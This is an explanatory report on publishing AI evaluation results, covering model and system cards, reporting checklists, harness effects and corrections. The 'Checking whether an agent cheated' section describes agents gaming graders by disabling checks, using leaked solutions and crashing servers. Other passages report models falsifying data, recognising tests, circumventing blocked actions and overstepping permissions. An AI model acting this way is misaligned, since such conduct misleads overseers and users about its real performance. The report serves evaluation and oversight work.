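# Publishing AI evaluation results so that users can judge reliability in deployment

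## What evaluation reports are for and what they leave out today

An evaluation report is a published account of how an artificial intelligence (AI) model or system performed in tests. Developers publish these reports when they release a model, and government institutes and independent evaluators publish their own. Companies, public agencies and professionals read them to decide whether a model will work reliably for their own purposes. The best-known forms are the model card and the system card. The model card began as a short summary of a model's performance and intended uses. The system card is a long document that a developer now publishes with a model, covering test results, safeguards and known limits.

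A retailer that wants an AI model to answer customers' questions about orders, deliveries and refunds might start from published results, because testing every candidate itself would be slow and expensive. The retailer is a downstream user, meaning that it will rely on a model made by someone else. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes relying on published results as common practice, partly because using a reported score requires no computation from the reader. The paper defines an evaluation as the systematic assessment of a model's behaviour in context, and a benchmark as a standardised set of data, tasks and metrics that makes evaluations comparable across models and over time. A useful benchmark for the retailer might consist of 500 invented support conversations, each with a correct resolution.

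The retailer's customers will use a complete system, though, and the published scores come from a model running inside someone else's system. The model is the trained component that produces the replies. The retailer will build a harness around it, which includes the instructions, the connection to the order database, the memory of earlier messages, and the limits on time and attempts. The developer's testers also used a harness, probably a different one. They may run a model with or without safeguards, which are protections added around it, such as classifiers that block harmful requests or answers. Scores also depend on the grader, which is the person, program or model that decides whether an output counts as a success. If a message promises a refund that company policy forbids, a grader that looks for a courteous and complete reply will pass it, but one that checks the policy will fail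 it.

Suppose a report gives a model a score of 94% on those 500 conversations. The retailer's customers write in Portuguese, attach photographs of broken goods and change their minds halfway through. Whether the model would do as well with them is a question of external validity, which is how well a test result holds under the real conditions that matter to the reader.

### Who writes the reports and who reads them

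Most of the evaluation results that buyers see come from developers at release. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research also test some models, sometimes in cooperation with the developer. Academics and operators of public leaderboards add many results after release. Reuel and colleagues gathered 248 post-release sources on social impacts, of which 211 came entirely from third parties.

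The readership is mostly professional. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 400 people conducted between October 2025 and April 2026. Among the 94 builders (people who develop AI or put it into products), 73% knew of system cards or had used them, compared with 68% of the 56 policymakers and 29% of the 250 end users. These percentages are rough because the team recruited through an online panel and personal contacts. In a scenario closer to the retailer's case, where builders had to choose between models for a product, 38% put information about the limits of a system's use among the three most useful features, compared with 15% in a low-stakes scenario that only asked them to judge an answer.

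### From model card to system card

Margaret Mitchell and eight co-authors proposed the model card in 2019. According to *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), they asked for basic information, intended uses, unintended but predictable uses, descriptions of the training and evaluation data, ethical considerations and caveats. They also wanted performance figures broken down by affected group, instrumentation and deployment environment, so the original proposal already addressed the retailer's worry about its own customers.

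Meta introduced system cards in February 2022, arguing that a model seldom works alone. Its example was an image classifier. The classifier always predicts what a picture shows, but one system may use that prediction to flag harmful posts and another to recommend posts. OpenAI similarly argued to the NTIA that a system's effects depend on usage policies, access controls and monitoring as well as on the model.

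Developers published very different things under these names. By March 2024 Google had issued a model card for PaLM 2 but no such document for Bard, the chatbot that ran on it. Meta had listed LLaMA's training data source by source, but described LLaMA 2's in a phrase. OpenAI had declined to disclose GPT-4's size, hardware or training method. The NTIA complained that readers could not tell whether a developer had deliberately withheld information or did not have it.

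The documents have since become very long. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) covers 22 model and system cards and their supporting pages, which total about 476,000 words. The system cards averaged 30,700 words, or roughly a hundred printed pages. Much of the newer material concerns dangerous capabilities and evaluation awareness, where a model detects that it is probably being tested, which can change its behaviour.

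### The Evaluation Cards audit

Long documents can still lack the details a reader needs to interpret a score. In *Evaluation Cards*, the broadest check for such gaps so far, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) combined leaderboards, test records and benchmark descriptions into one database. In June 2026 it held 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,955 results contributed by 30 organisations. They used software to check each record for missing fields, using a list they drew from 52 papers on evaluation practice and from interviews.

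For an ordinary benchmark, they required only two settings, the temperature, which controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words, and the maximum length of an answer. For agentic benchmarks, in which a model works through many steps with tools, they also required the harness, the evaluation plan and its limits. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 48,698 (96.5%) lacked at least one required field. The maximum length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%, and no agentic result came with a plan or limits. An outsider who repeats such a test and gets a lower score cannot know whether the original was wrong or the settings differed. On 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, the developers' records contained none of the basic fields, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average.

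The software checked only the database, so a temperature setting that a developer published in the appendix of a system card counts as missing if nobody copied it into the record.

For each benchmark, the team computed a completeness score over 28 fields, such as the benchmark's goals, scoring and known limitations. The score is the plain average of the fields, each of which counts from 0 to 1. The median benchmark scored 10.7%, the equivalent of three fields out of 28. This low figure partly reflects how the team built the database. Most of the descriptive fields come from separate benchmark cards, which a language model compiles from papers and repositories, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching card. Among the benchmarks with GPT-5 results, the 64 with a card averaged 93% and the rest 11%. So the median mainly shows that two thirds of benchmarks have no card in the database.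 Their creators may have documented them well elsewhere, but a buyer would have to look for that documentation.

The audit also found that only one party had reported results for 98.2% of 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, so nearly all lacked a second measurement for comparison. The single party is often someone other than the developer. For example, third parties reported 186 of GPT-5's 213 results. Results from the developer alone were most common on agentic benchmarks (15.1%) and general ones (12.5%), and rare on safety benchmarks (0.8%).

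Where second measurements exist, they often disagree, though how often depends heavily on which cases are counted. In 181 groups, more than one organisation had scored the same model on the same benchmark and metric, and in 94 of these (51.9%) the scores were more than 5% of the metric's scale apart. Among all pairs with more than one reporting party, whether or not their scores could be matched in this way, 7.2% had such a gap. The 51.9% figure is the most likely to be quoted, but neither figure supports the claim that half of all AI test results are wrong. The 181 groups are a small, non-random part of the corpus.

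Individual gaps can be large. Reported scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ran from 84.7% to 98.9%. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, one organisation reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 and another reported 61.8%. Different settings may explain much of this, and so may comparing scores that belong to different models or benchmarks. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of several sizes, and when Reuel and colleagues checked a sample of their automatic name-matching, it was right for 98.3% of models but only 77.4% of benchmarks. The 5% threshold also does not account for chance variation, which matters on a small benchmark. The retailer can fairly conclude that a difference of a few points between two models should not decide the purchase when the scores come from different sources.

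### How much coverage differs between developers

No two of the developers' own model cards report quite the same information. Campsie and colleagues found dozens of quantitative tests in some cards and a handful in others. When two cards shared a benchmark, the developers had often used different task subsets, harnesses or levels of reasoning effort. xAI did not publish an extensive model card until Grok 4.6. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a companion site comparing 28 models from nine developers, dates Grok 4.6 to August 2026.

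Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that almost all leading developers report results on capability benchmarks, but that results on responsible-AI benchmarks, which cover matters such as safety, fairness and factuality, remain sparse. AI News noted that only one model in the report's comparison, Claude Opus 4.5, had results on more than two of the responsible-AI benchmarks. The AI Index report also shows that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on 100 indicators, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. These scores partly reflect developers' willingness to prepare their own submissions. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), developers that did so scored about twice as high as those whose submissions the index team had to compile.

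Developers rank differently depending on the subject assessed. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine developers on evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. Two of the index's six domains, risk assessment and information sharing, bear on evaluation reports. Risk assessment includes tests for dangerous capabilities and access for outside testers. The last column below comes from the earlier study of social impacts by Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, who rated how much detail developers' release documents gave on seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and unequal performance across groups of people. On their scale, 0 means no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a result with little method, and 3 enough detail to interpret the result.

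| Developer | Risk assessment, Future of Life Institute | Information sharing, Future of Life Institute | Social-impact detail (0–3), Reuel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | 0.51 |
| OpenAI | C+ | B- | 0.74 |
| Google / Google DeepMind | C+ | B- | 1.30 |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | 1.18 |
| Z.ai | F | D | 0.29 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D | not in sample shown |
| xAI | D- | D | not in sample shown |
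| DeepSeek | F | D- | 0.77 |
| Mistral | F | D- | 0.32 |

Anthropic has the Future of Life Institute's best grade for information sharing but a lower social-impact score than Google, Meta, OpenAI or DeepSeek. Mistral, which the institute ranks last overall, averaged 1.36 on unequal performance across groups, the highest of the seven developers here with a score. The columns measure different things at different dates. The information-sharing grade counts whether a company answered the institute's survey and endorsed a statement on superintelligence, and the institute acknowledges that it struggles to separate poor disclosure from poor practice. But a retailer with customers in many languages probably cares more about unequal performance than about most of what counts towards a B+ for information sharing.

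Third-party evaluators fill some of the gap. Across the social-impact study, developers' reports averaged 0.77 for detail, while third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. This probably overstates the difference, because the team found third-party evaluations by searching for each topic, whereas a developer scores zero for every topic it skips. One interviewee at a for-profit developer said social-impact tests often run only if they help product adoption, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulator.

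Among open-weight models, which anyone can download, popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in the depth of model cards, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026). Whether a card included safety terms varied with the developer. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored the documentation of 39 models from 13 providers against criteria based on the EU's AI Act, with totals from 18 to 38 out of 42 points. Apertus 70B, which Swiss AI designed with that law in mind, scored highest.

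Even information that developers publish can be hard to find. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) counted 947 section names in the documents of five frontier models and 100 model cards from the Hugging Face platform. Usage information alone appeared under 97 labels. Developers have not promised to make their reporting more alike, either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rated their commitments to share evaluation results from 0% to 77%.

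### What a user needs from a report

The retailer needs three things from any of these documents. First, it needs to know which version of the model the testers ran, in what harness, with which safeguards running, and who or what did the grading. Second, it needs the failure rate and the number of attempts behind it. At 94% success, a support desk that handles 10,000 conversations a week would mishandle 600 of them, and some of those errors would be refunds it did not owe. Third, it needs some reason to believe that the rate carries over to its own customers, tools and policies. A benchmark score can provide that only if the report explains how the test resembled the work.

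## Describing what was tested and keeping the record correct

Readers can interpret a score only if they know what produced it, and several groups have drawn up checklists of what a report should state. The most detailed is the STREAM reporting standard, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, academia and civil society. They wrote it for tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, but most of its questions apply equally well to a customer-service test. Canada's innovation ministry, ISED, published a shorter minimum list, *What information should AI evaluators share?* (2026), in a series by an international network of government AI institutes. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the people and circumstances behind a test.

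### The fields and the mistakes they prevent

An entry should open with the purpose of the test and the kind of use it represents. ISED distinguishes tests that imitate a typical user from those that imitate a specialist or a malicious one. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025), a 27-question form from Meta, separates tests for improving a model, choosing between models, approving a deployment and advancing research. A test for improving a model often concentrates on its weak spots, as several in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) do. OpenAI built its "Production Benchmarks" around real conversations that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average production traffic, the real requests a released system handles. A buyer who misses the warning will conclude that the model fails far more often than it does. McCaslin and colleagues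 also want the report to state which results would establish or rule out the capability being tested. For the retailer, that might mean a pass mark for the support agent.

A model's name rarely identifies exactly what was tested. In the Astra card, the outside results from Apollo Research came from a near-final version of the model, and those from Gray Swan, a security-testing company, came from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) with safeguards enabled. Some of the biology scores came from a "helpful-only" version, trained to comply with requests that the released model would refuse. OpenAI also says that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched. If a report omits the exact version, readers will attribute another version's results to the product on sale. They also cannot tell whether a drop in quality after an update means that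 the report was wrong or that the model changed.

A report should also give the settings, prompts, tools and limits used in testing. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, a proposal unrelated to the Evaluation Cards database, want every score reported with its metric and prompting method. Their sample card for OLMo 2, a small open model, gives a score of 85.1 on a set of school mathematics problems and records that the prompt contained eight worked examples, so someone who supplies no examples should not expect the same score. They also want the card to list the languages and kinds of input tested, because a developer may claim that a model supports Portuguese or accepts photographs when no one has tested either. For an agent, the entry needs the tools, the number of steps and attempts, and any standing instructions. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol a written policy on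 when to ask for the user's approval, the rate of harmful outcomes in simulated office work fell from 18.8% to 8.0%. A reader who sees only the lower figure may expect it from the model without the policy.

Testers can leave safeguards on or switch them off, and either choice can mislead. McCaslin and colleagues cite reports that gave results only with safeguards on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone got around them. With safeguards off, the released product can look less protected than it is. OpenAI's system card reports tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, on the main model alone, without the classifiers that also protect the product. The same card reports tests for users under 18 with the relevant protections in place. Each result therefore needs its own line naming the safeguards and whether they were on, because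 one general statement at the front of a report can't cover these differences.

The retailer also has reason to care whether the test included classifiers, because they sometimes block harmless messages, such as a complaint about a kitchen knife that arrived with a broken blade. A success rate measured without classifiers could overstate the service that customers get. The best entry gives results with and without classifiers, and STREAM includes a question about results under alternative conditions.

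A report should give the number, format, language, date and origin of the test items, and include an example item. The date matters because correct answers can change, as ISED shows with the question "Who is the current Prime Minister of Canada?" The origin matters because test questions or answers in a model's training data inflate its score, a problem called contamination. Bordes and colleagues explain that public items allow comparison with earlier work but may have leaked into training data, while private items are less likely to have leaked but prevent outsiders from repeating the test.

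OpenAI's cybersecurity results show how much a model's scores can differ between known and recently disclosed software flaws. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family as Astra, scored 81.7% on a benchmark of known flaws, but OpenAI suspects that exposure to those flaws in training inflated the score. On an internal version with recently disclosed flaws, its best success rate was 5.5%. The newer flaws may be harder, so contamination may not explain the whole gap. Still, a reader who saw only the 81.7% would expect far too much of the model on new software.

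Testers should also disclose any changes to a published benchmark. McCaslin and colleagues describe a laboratory-protocol test that OpenAI converted from multiple choice to open questions. The change made the test harder and more realistic, but anyone comparing the result with older multiple-choice scores would underrate the model.

The grader can distort a score as much as the questions can. If people did the grading, STREAM requires a description of who they were, how they worked and how often they agreed. If a model did it, the report should name that model, describe any modifications and state whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or other automated graders. Without these details, a reader may mistake the grader's bias for the tested model's ability. For instance, an automated grader that misclassifies refusals can push every score in one direction.

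The scoring rule can change which model ranks higher. On HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to clinicians, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64.1 with answers averaging 3,228 characters, and GPT-6 Sol scored 59.5 with answers less than half as long. Longer answers have more chances to satisfy the grading criteria, so OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points at the same rate below that length. This adjustment lowers GPT-5.6 Sol's score to 60.5 and raises GPT-6 Sol's to 60.8. OpenAI publishes both sets of scores with the average lengths, so a hospital that prefers thorough answers can use the unadjusted scores.

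Readers need a baseline to interpret a score. McCaslin and colleagues want reports to state who the human participants were, how the testers recruited them and how their test differed from the model's. If there was no human baseline, the report should explain why and offer another comparison. They note that some reports have claimed scores "above human average" without saying who the humans were. A model that beats untrained volunteers may still do worse than the retailer's own staff.

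Comparisons with older models need similar care. On a fixed set of jailbreak prompts about high-risk biology, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% and Astra refused 97.3%. The prompts came from attacker models told to defeat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected the older models to do badly. The gap probably overstates how much better Astra would do against attacks designed for it.

Finally, the entry should identify who ran the test, who paid for it, and how much time and access the testers had. Apollo Research had three days with Astra. In one simulated research task, the model falsified data in 0.17% of 10,000 runs. Apollo did not treat the low rates it measured as substantial evidence either way, because testing was short and the model often recognised that it was being tested. A reader who saw only the 0.17% figure might conclude that an independent evaluator had cleared the model.

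Reports usually leave out the circumstances of testing. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from 0 (nothing reported) to 2 (comprehensive). The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, but 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Twelve reports mentioned the evaluators' expertise, and three mentioned their background.

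### How the checklists compare

The three lists overlap most on the test's purpose, method and uncertainty, and less on the people behind the test and what happens after publication.

| Field | STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues | Minimum list, ISED | Audit Cards, Staufer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Capability, threat, and results that would settle the matter | Intent and context of use | Goal, scope and type of evaluation |
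| Model and settings | Exact version and method of getting its best performance | Version, settings and prompts | Model alone or with surrounding software |
| Safeguards | Separate question | No separate item | Part of the evaluators' access |
| Test items | Number, type and an example | Content, language, date, public or private | Left to guidance on each type of test |
| Grader | Process, and agreement with people or other graders | Grader's prompt and version, extent of human checks | Left to guidance on each type of test |
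| Uncertainty | Uncertainty measures and number of runs | Confidence intervals in almost all cases | General statement of limitations |
| Human baseline | Details, or a reason for having none | No separate item | No separate item |
| Tester's interests | No separate question | Conflicts of interest | Selection, pay, expertise and background |
| Expiry and corrections | No separate question | No separate item | When results become obsolete, and how to seek corrections |

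A developer could use STREAM for the test itself and add the last two rows from Audit Cards. The Canadian list is the easiest to apply to a small evaluation, but it does not single out safeguards, so a report could follow it and still leave them unclear.

The US standards agency NIST has a draft with a different scope, AI 800-2, which covers automatically graded benchmarks for language models and agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the draft in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. Its three parts deal with setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST does not appear to have issued a final version, so a report that claims to follow AI 800-2 should specify the January draft. In November 2026 the agency opened a separate draft for comment, *Towards Best Practices for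 Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI, and uplift studies measure how much a model improves people's performance on a task.

AI 800-2 has already shaped other guidance. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the NIST draft and still links to it. The ten-member network completed this document, its first best-practice guidance, in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It gives detailed advice on running automated tests and recommends checking automated grading against human judgements on a representative sample. But agents and the interpretation of results are outside its scope, and the retailer needs help with both.

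Developers may object that such lists add work when several teams are often already writing parts of a report against a commercial deadline. McCaslin and colleagues reply that a common standard saves time by settling in advance what is essential, and they supply a three-page template. Dhar and colleagues suggest that software could draft the fields from existing documents for the authors to check, and they oppose requiring tests that need excessive computing power. ISED would scale the expected detail to the system's risk and potential impact. These replies are convincing for most fields, since a tester already knows the model version, the tools and whether the safeguards were on. They are weaker for human baselines and human checks of the grader, which are expensive. STREAM partly allows for this by accepting an explanation in place of a human baseline.

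The other common objection is that developers will learn to fill in the form without improving the test. ISED warns that overly rigid approaches may encourage gaming, and favours templates that evaluators can adapt. The risk is real because the checklists assess reporting, so a candid account of a poor test can score well. Staufer and colleagues would give full marks to a report that admitted to having no review process and justified the omission. They address the risk by requiring reasons for each choice, which at least gives critics something to examine. McCaslin and colleagues ask which findings would have overturned the report's conclusions, and whether the developer registered those conditions beforehand. Doing so makes it harder to choose a flattering interpretation afterwards, but the developer can still choose tests on which its model does well.

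If a field contains details that would help an attacker, STREAM allows the developer to show those details to an independent party and publish that party's statement instead.

### Checking whether an agent cheated

An agent can complete a test without doing the work the test was meant to measure. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe how the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, built an AI tool to search the transcripts of its past tests for such cases. The transcripts record what the agent did at each step. The tool found two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, an agent finds information that gives away the answer, such as a published walkthrough or a later version of the code it is supposed to repair. In grader gaming, an agent exploits a gap in the automated scoring, for instance by disabling the checks that its code should pass.

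Successful cheating was rare on two public benchmarks. It appeared in at least 0.3% of the logs on Cybench, a set of security challenges. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, at least 0.1% of the logs showed successful cheating through solution contamination and at least 0.2% through grader gaming. On an internal security benchmark, however, agents succeeded in at least 4.8% of the logs by crashing the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. If an agent had an overall success rate of 30% on that benchmark, about one in six of its successes would be false. The search may have missed cases, so the true rates could be higher.

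The same thing could happen at the retailer's support desk. If the grader checks only whether a case is marked "resolved", an agent can pass by changing the status without sending the refund.

Hamin and Edelman recommend closing loopholes in the tasks, telling the agent the rules, and reviewing transcripts, using AI tools to help human reviewers cover more of them. They also want common expectations for each benchmark about what agents may do. Because an internet search can be legitimate in one test and cheating in another, two organisations with different rules will report different scores for the same behaviour. A report on an agent should therefore state the rules, how many transcripts the testers reviewed and by what method, any cheating they found, and whether they counted those runs as failures. If the report mentions no review, the reader should treat the success rate as a possible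 overestimate.

### From a bare score to a full entry

Suppose a developer advertises that its support agent "resolves 94% of customer queries", based on 470 successes in 500 test conversations. A fuller entry, with invented details, might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Estimate how often the agent settles routine order, delivery and refund queries within company policy; attempted fraud excluded |
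| Model | Model X, release of 3 August 2026, medium reasoning effort, default temperature |
| Harness | Published instructions; order-lookup and refund tools; at most 20 steps and five minutes; one attempt per conversation |
| Safeguards | Developer's standard classifiers on; human approval of refunds off |
| Test items | 500 unpublished text conversations in English, which contractors wrote in June 2026; one example attached |
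| Transcript review | Software searched all 500 transcripts and two people read those it flagged; in 10 apparent successes the agent had closed the case without sending the refund, and these now count as failures |
| Grader | A language model with a policy checklist; after the transcript review, support staff re-graded 100 random conversations and agreed on 93, finding the grader too lenient in 5 and too strict in 2 |
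| Result | 460 of 500 (92%); 95% confidence interval about 89% to 94% |
| Baseline | 12 experienced support staff with the same tools and policy resolved 96 of 100 conversations from the same set |
| Tester | Developer's own evaluation team; no outside review |
| Expiry | New test after a change to the model, instructions, tools or safeguards |

The retailer can now see a rate of 92%, with a confidence interval (a range of true rates compatible with the test data) of about five points. The check by support staff suggests that even 92% is too high. Staff would have failed five conversations that the grader passed and passed two that it failed. That net difference of three in a hundred puts the rate nearer 89%. At 10,000 conversations a week, that would mean about 1,100 failures instead of the 600 implied by the advertisement.

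The testers had switched off human approval of refunds, which the retailer plans to use, so some of those failures might never reach a customer. But nobody tested Portuguese or photographs, so the retailer has no evidence about either, however good the result for English text.

### Corrections, and when to test again

Evaluation reports contain errors, and users may act on a wrong figure before it is corrected. OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September 2026 and by the end of the month had added six dated entries to the change log at the top. In one, dated 22 September, OpenAI reported that a misconfiguration had affected Astra's HealthBench results and that it had replaced them. A note beside the table repeats this, which helps readers who go straight to the numbers. But the log doesn't include the old figures or describe the misconfiguration. A clinic that had chosen Astra based on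 the earlier scores would need its own saved copy of the card to find out whether the corrected scores were better or worse.

A log entry of 9 September concerns claims about alignment, which here means whether the model stays within the limits its users and developers set. OpenAI clarified which tests it had built after training the model and expanded its discussion of limitations. The card now warns that a model with a clean record on these tests may still break some restrictions in other situations. The log lists no new scores for this entry, but the change matters to anyone who had taken zero failures as a guarantee.

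A useful log entry gives the date, the affected result, the old and new values, the cause, and whether the conclusion still holds. An entry for the support agent could read: "12 October 2026: We corrected the success rate from 94% to 92% because the grader had passed ten cases in which the agent sent no refund. The agent still scores below experienced staff." Earlier versions of the report should stay available so that buyers can check the version they relied on.

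A change to a test can look like a change in the model. The main text of the Astra card gives 5% as the rate at which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a blocked action. On 22 September, OpenAI added results from slightly updated versions of several alignment tests to the appendix, where the rate is 7.3% for Sol and 4.3% for GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model. Someone who compared Sol's rate in the main text with Luna's in the appendix would find them almost equal, although they differ by three percentage points on the same version of the test.

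OpenAI also warns against comparing cards this way. Its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so scores from earlier cards generally can't be compared with new ones unless both appear in the same table. Developers can fix this by running the older model again under the new conditions, as OpenAI did with Sol.

How much of a test the developer must repeat depends on what has changed. A new model version needs a new run, even if the product keeps its name. If only the grader changes, testers can often regrade saved answers instead, but they must do so for every model in the comparison. The International Network recommends always using the same scoring criteria and graders when comparing models, though prompts may differ between models if the aim is to find the best each can do. It also advises testers who refine a test as they go to record what they changed, why, and how the results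 changed.

If only the safeguards change, results from testing the model alone still hold, but testers need to repeat the tests that depended on the safeguards. If the harness changes, they need to rerun the tests because the agent may now have different tools, instructions or limits, and they may also need new ones. When OpenAI put the unchanged Astra model into "dots", agents that run continuously and take on one task after another, it repeated several of its earlier alignment tests and found broadly similar results. It also wrote a test for something the earlier ones did not cover, which was whether the agent could keep track of its permissions across a series of tasks. Moderate oversteps, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, appeared in 8.6% of samples when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% when there were ten.

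Staufer and colleagues suggest that a report should state in advance what would make its findings obsolete, such as substantial further training, a change to the system's components or use in a new setting. The retailer's move from English to Portuguese would be a new setting, even if the developer changed nothing.

Users will sometimes find mistakes before the developer does. Dhar and colleagues propose that every report link to a form for challenging its claims and name the team that must answer. The developer would publish its review criteria and deadlines, and respond to any confirmed mistake with a correction or a further test.

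## How results change with the conditions of use

Even a complete and accurate entry describes only one set of conditions, and the retailer will run the model under others. The retailer's harness will differ from the tester's, and the hosting company, the users, and the cases may differ too. Researchers have measured the effect of each of these differences, and some of the effects are larger than the gaps between competing models.

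### Harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests of general reasoning. A model gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. To score well, it must finish without using many more actions than people do. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on these games in one harness and 70.3% in another.

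The harnesses differ mainly in what information the model retains. The standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. It also uses compaction, which summarises a long history so that the model can keep working from it.

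OpenAI had already examined the effect of memory after an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems with the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to interpret the game from scratch each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI reran the public games with retained reasoning and compaction, the settings it uses in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

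The most detailed comparison covers GPT-6 Astra, the September predecessor of version 6.2. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, gives the model's score and the cost of the run at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before acting.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
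|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

News coverage mostly quoted 62.7% and 99.9%, the best score in each harness, but these come from different effort levels. The harness made a difference of 45 points at high effort and 36 at maximum effort. The effort setting mattered a lot in the standard harness, where scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, and hardly at all in the adapter, though scores so close to 100% have little room to vary. A buyer who concluded from the standard runs that maximum effort is essential would be focusing on the wrong setting. They would also overestimate the bill, since the adapter runs were cheaper at every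 effort level.

The choice of harness can also change which model comes first. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%, about eleven points above GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% on that harness and 97.5% with an adapter. ARC Prize's results page lists one figure per model: 100% for Astra, 97.72% for Fable and 97.46% for Argon. Fable and Argon are nearly tied on that page but more than 30 points apart on the standard harness.

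That page also lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in the standard harness and 99.95% for GPT-6 with the adapter, so the gap between them reflects more than one summer's progress in models. In the standard harness alone, the best score still rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, therefore overstates its case (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI had linked to the 99.9% score). Retained reasoning and compaction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score only to 38.3% on the public games, so the newer model must account for much of the rest.

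OpenAI recommends that people comparing models rely on tests that use its production settings. ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that its official scores exclude provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. OpenAI benefits from the higher score its settings produce, but its argument is sound for anyone who will use those settings. ARC Prize's approach makes sense for comparing developers, although an identical interface can still handicap some models more than others. For example, OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, but the standard harness removes it. Since September, ARC Prize has committed to reporting both results with clear labels, which is also the best solution for an evaluation report.

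For a company that builds on OpenAI's own interface with both settings on, the 100% score is good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can work out unfamiliar, rule-bound puzzles efficiently. A company that connects several developers' models through one generic interface should expect a score closer to 70.3% if that interface drops the reasoning between steps. Neither figure is much evidence of how well the model would handle refund disputes. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals, and do not represent the complexity of the real world.

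The retailer can still use the finding about memory. Suppose a customer gives an order number in the first message, sends several photographs and asks for a refund twenty messages later. If the retailer's software cuts off old messages to save money, the agent may ask for the number again or look up the wrong order. The developer measured the 92% using a harness with its own memory rules, so the retailer needs to know whether its software follows the same rules.

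A harness can also add abilities. ARC Prize tried GPT-6 Astra in a third setup, called PRO-LONG, that let it write and run code. The model wrote programs to read maps, plan routes and, for one maze game, predict the movements of patrols. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and warns that the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

### Serving

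How a model is run also affects its answers. Many companies may advertise the same open-weight model, but each chooses its own software, default settings and numerical precision. Storing the weights at lower precision saves memory and money but can make the answers worse.

In August 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis compared hosts of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It gave each host the same 30 problems from a mathematics competition and repeated the set 32 times. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Simon Willison, 2025) reports that several hosts scored 93.3%, while Amazon scored 83.3% and Microsoft's Azure 80.0%. Microsoft traced its shortfall to an older version of the serving software, which ignored the setting for reasoning effort, so customers who asked for high effort got medium.

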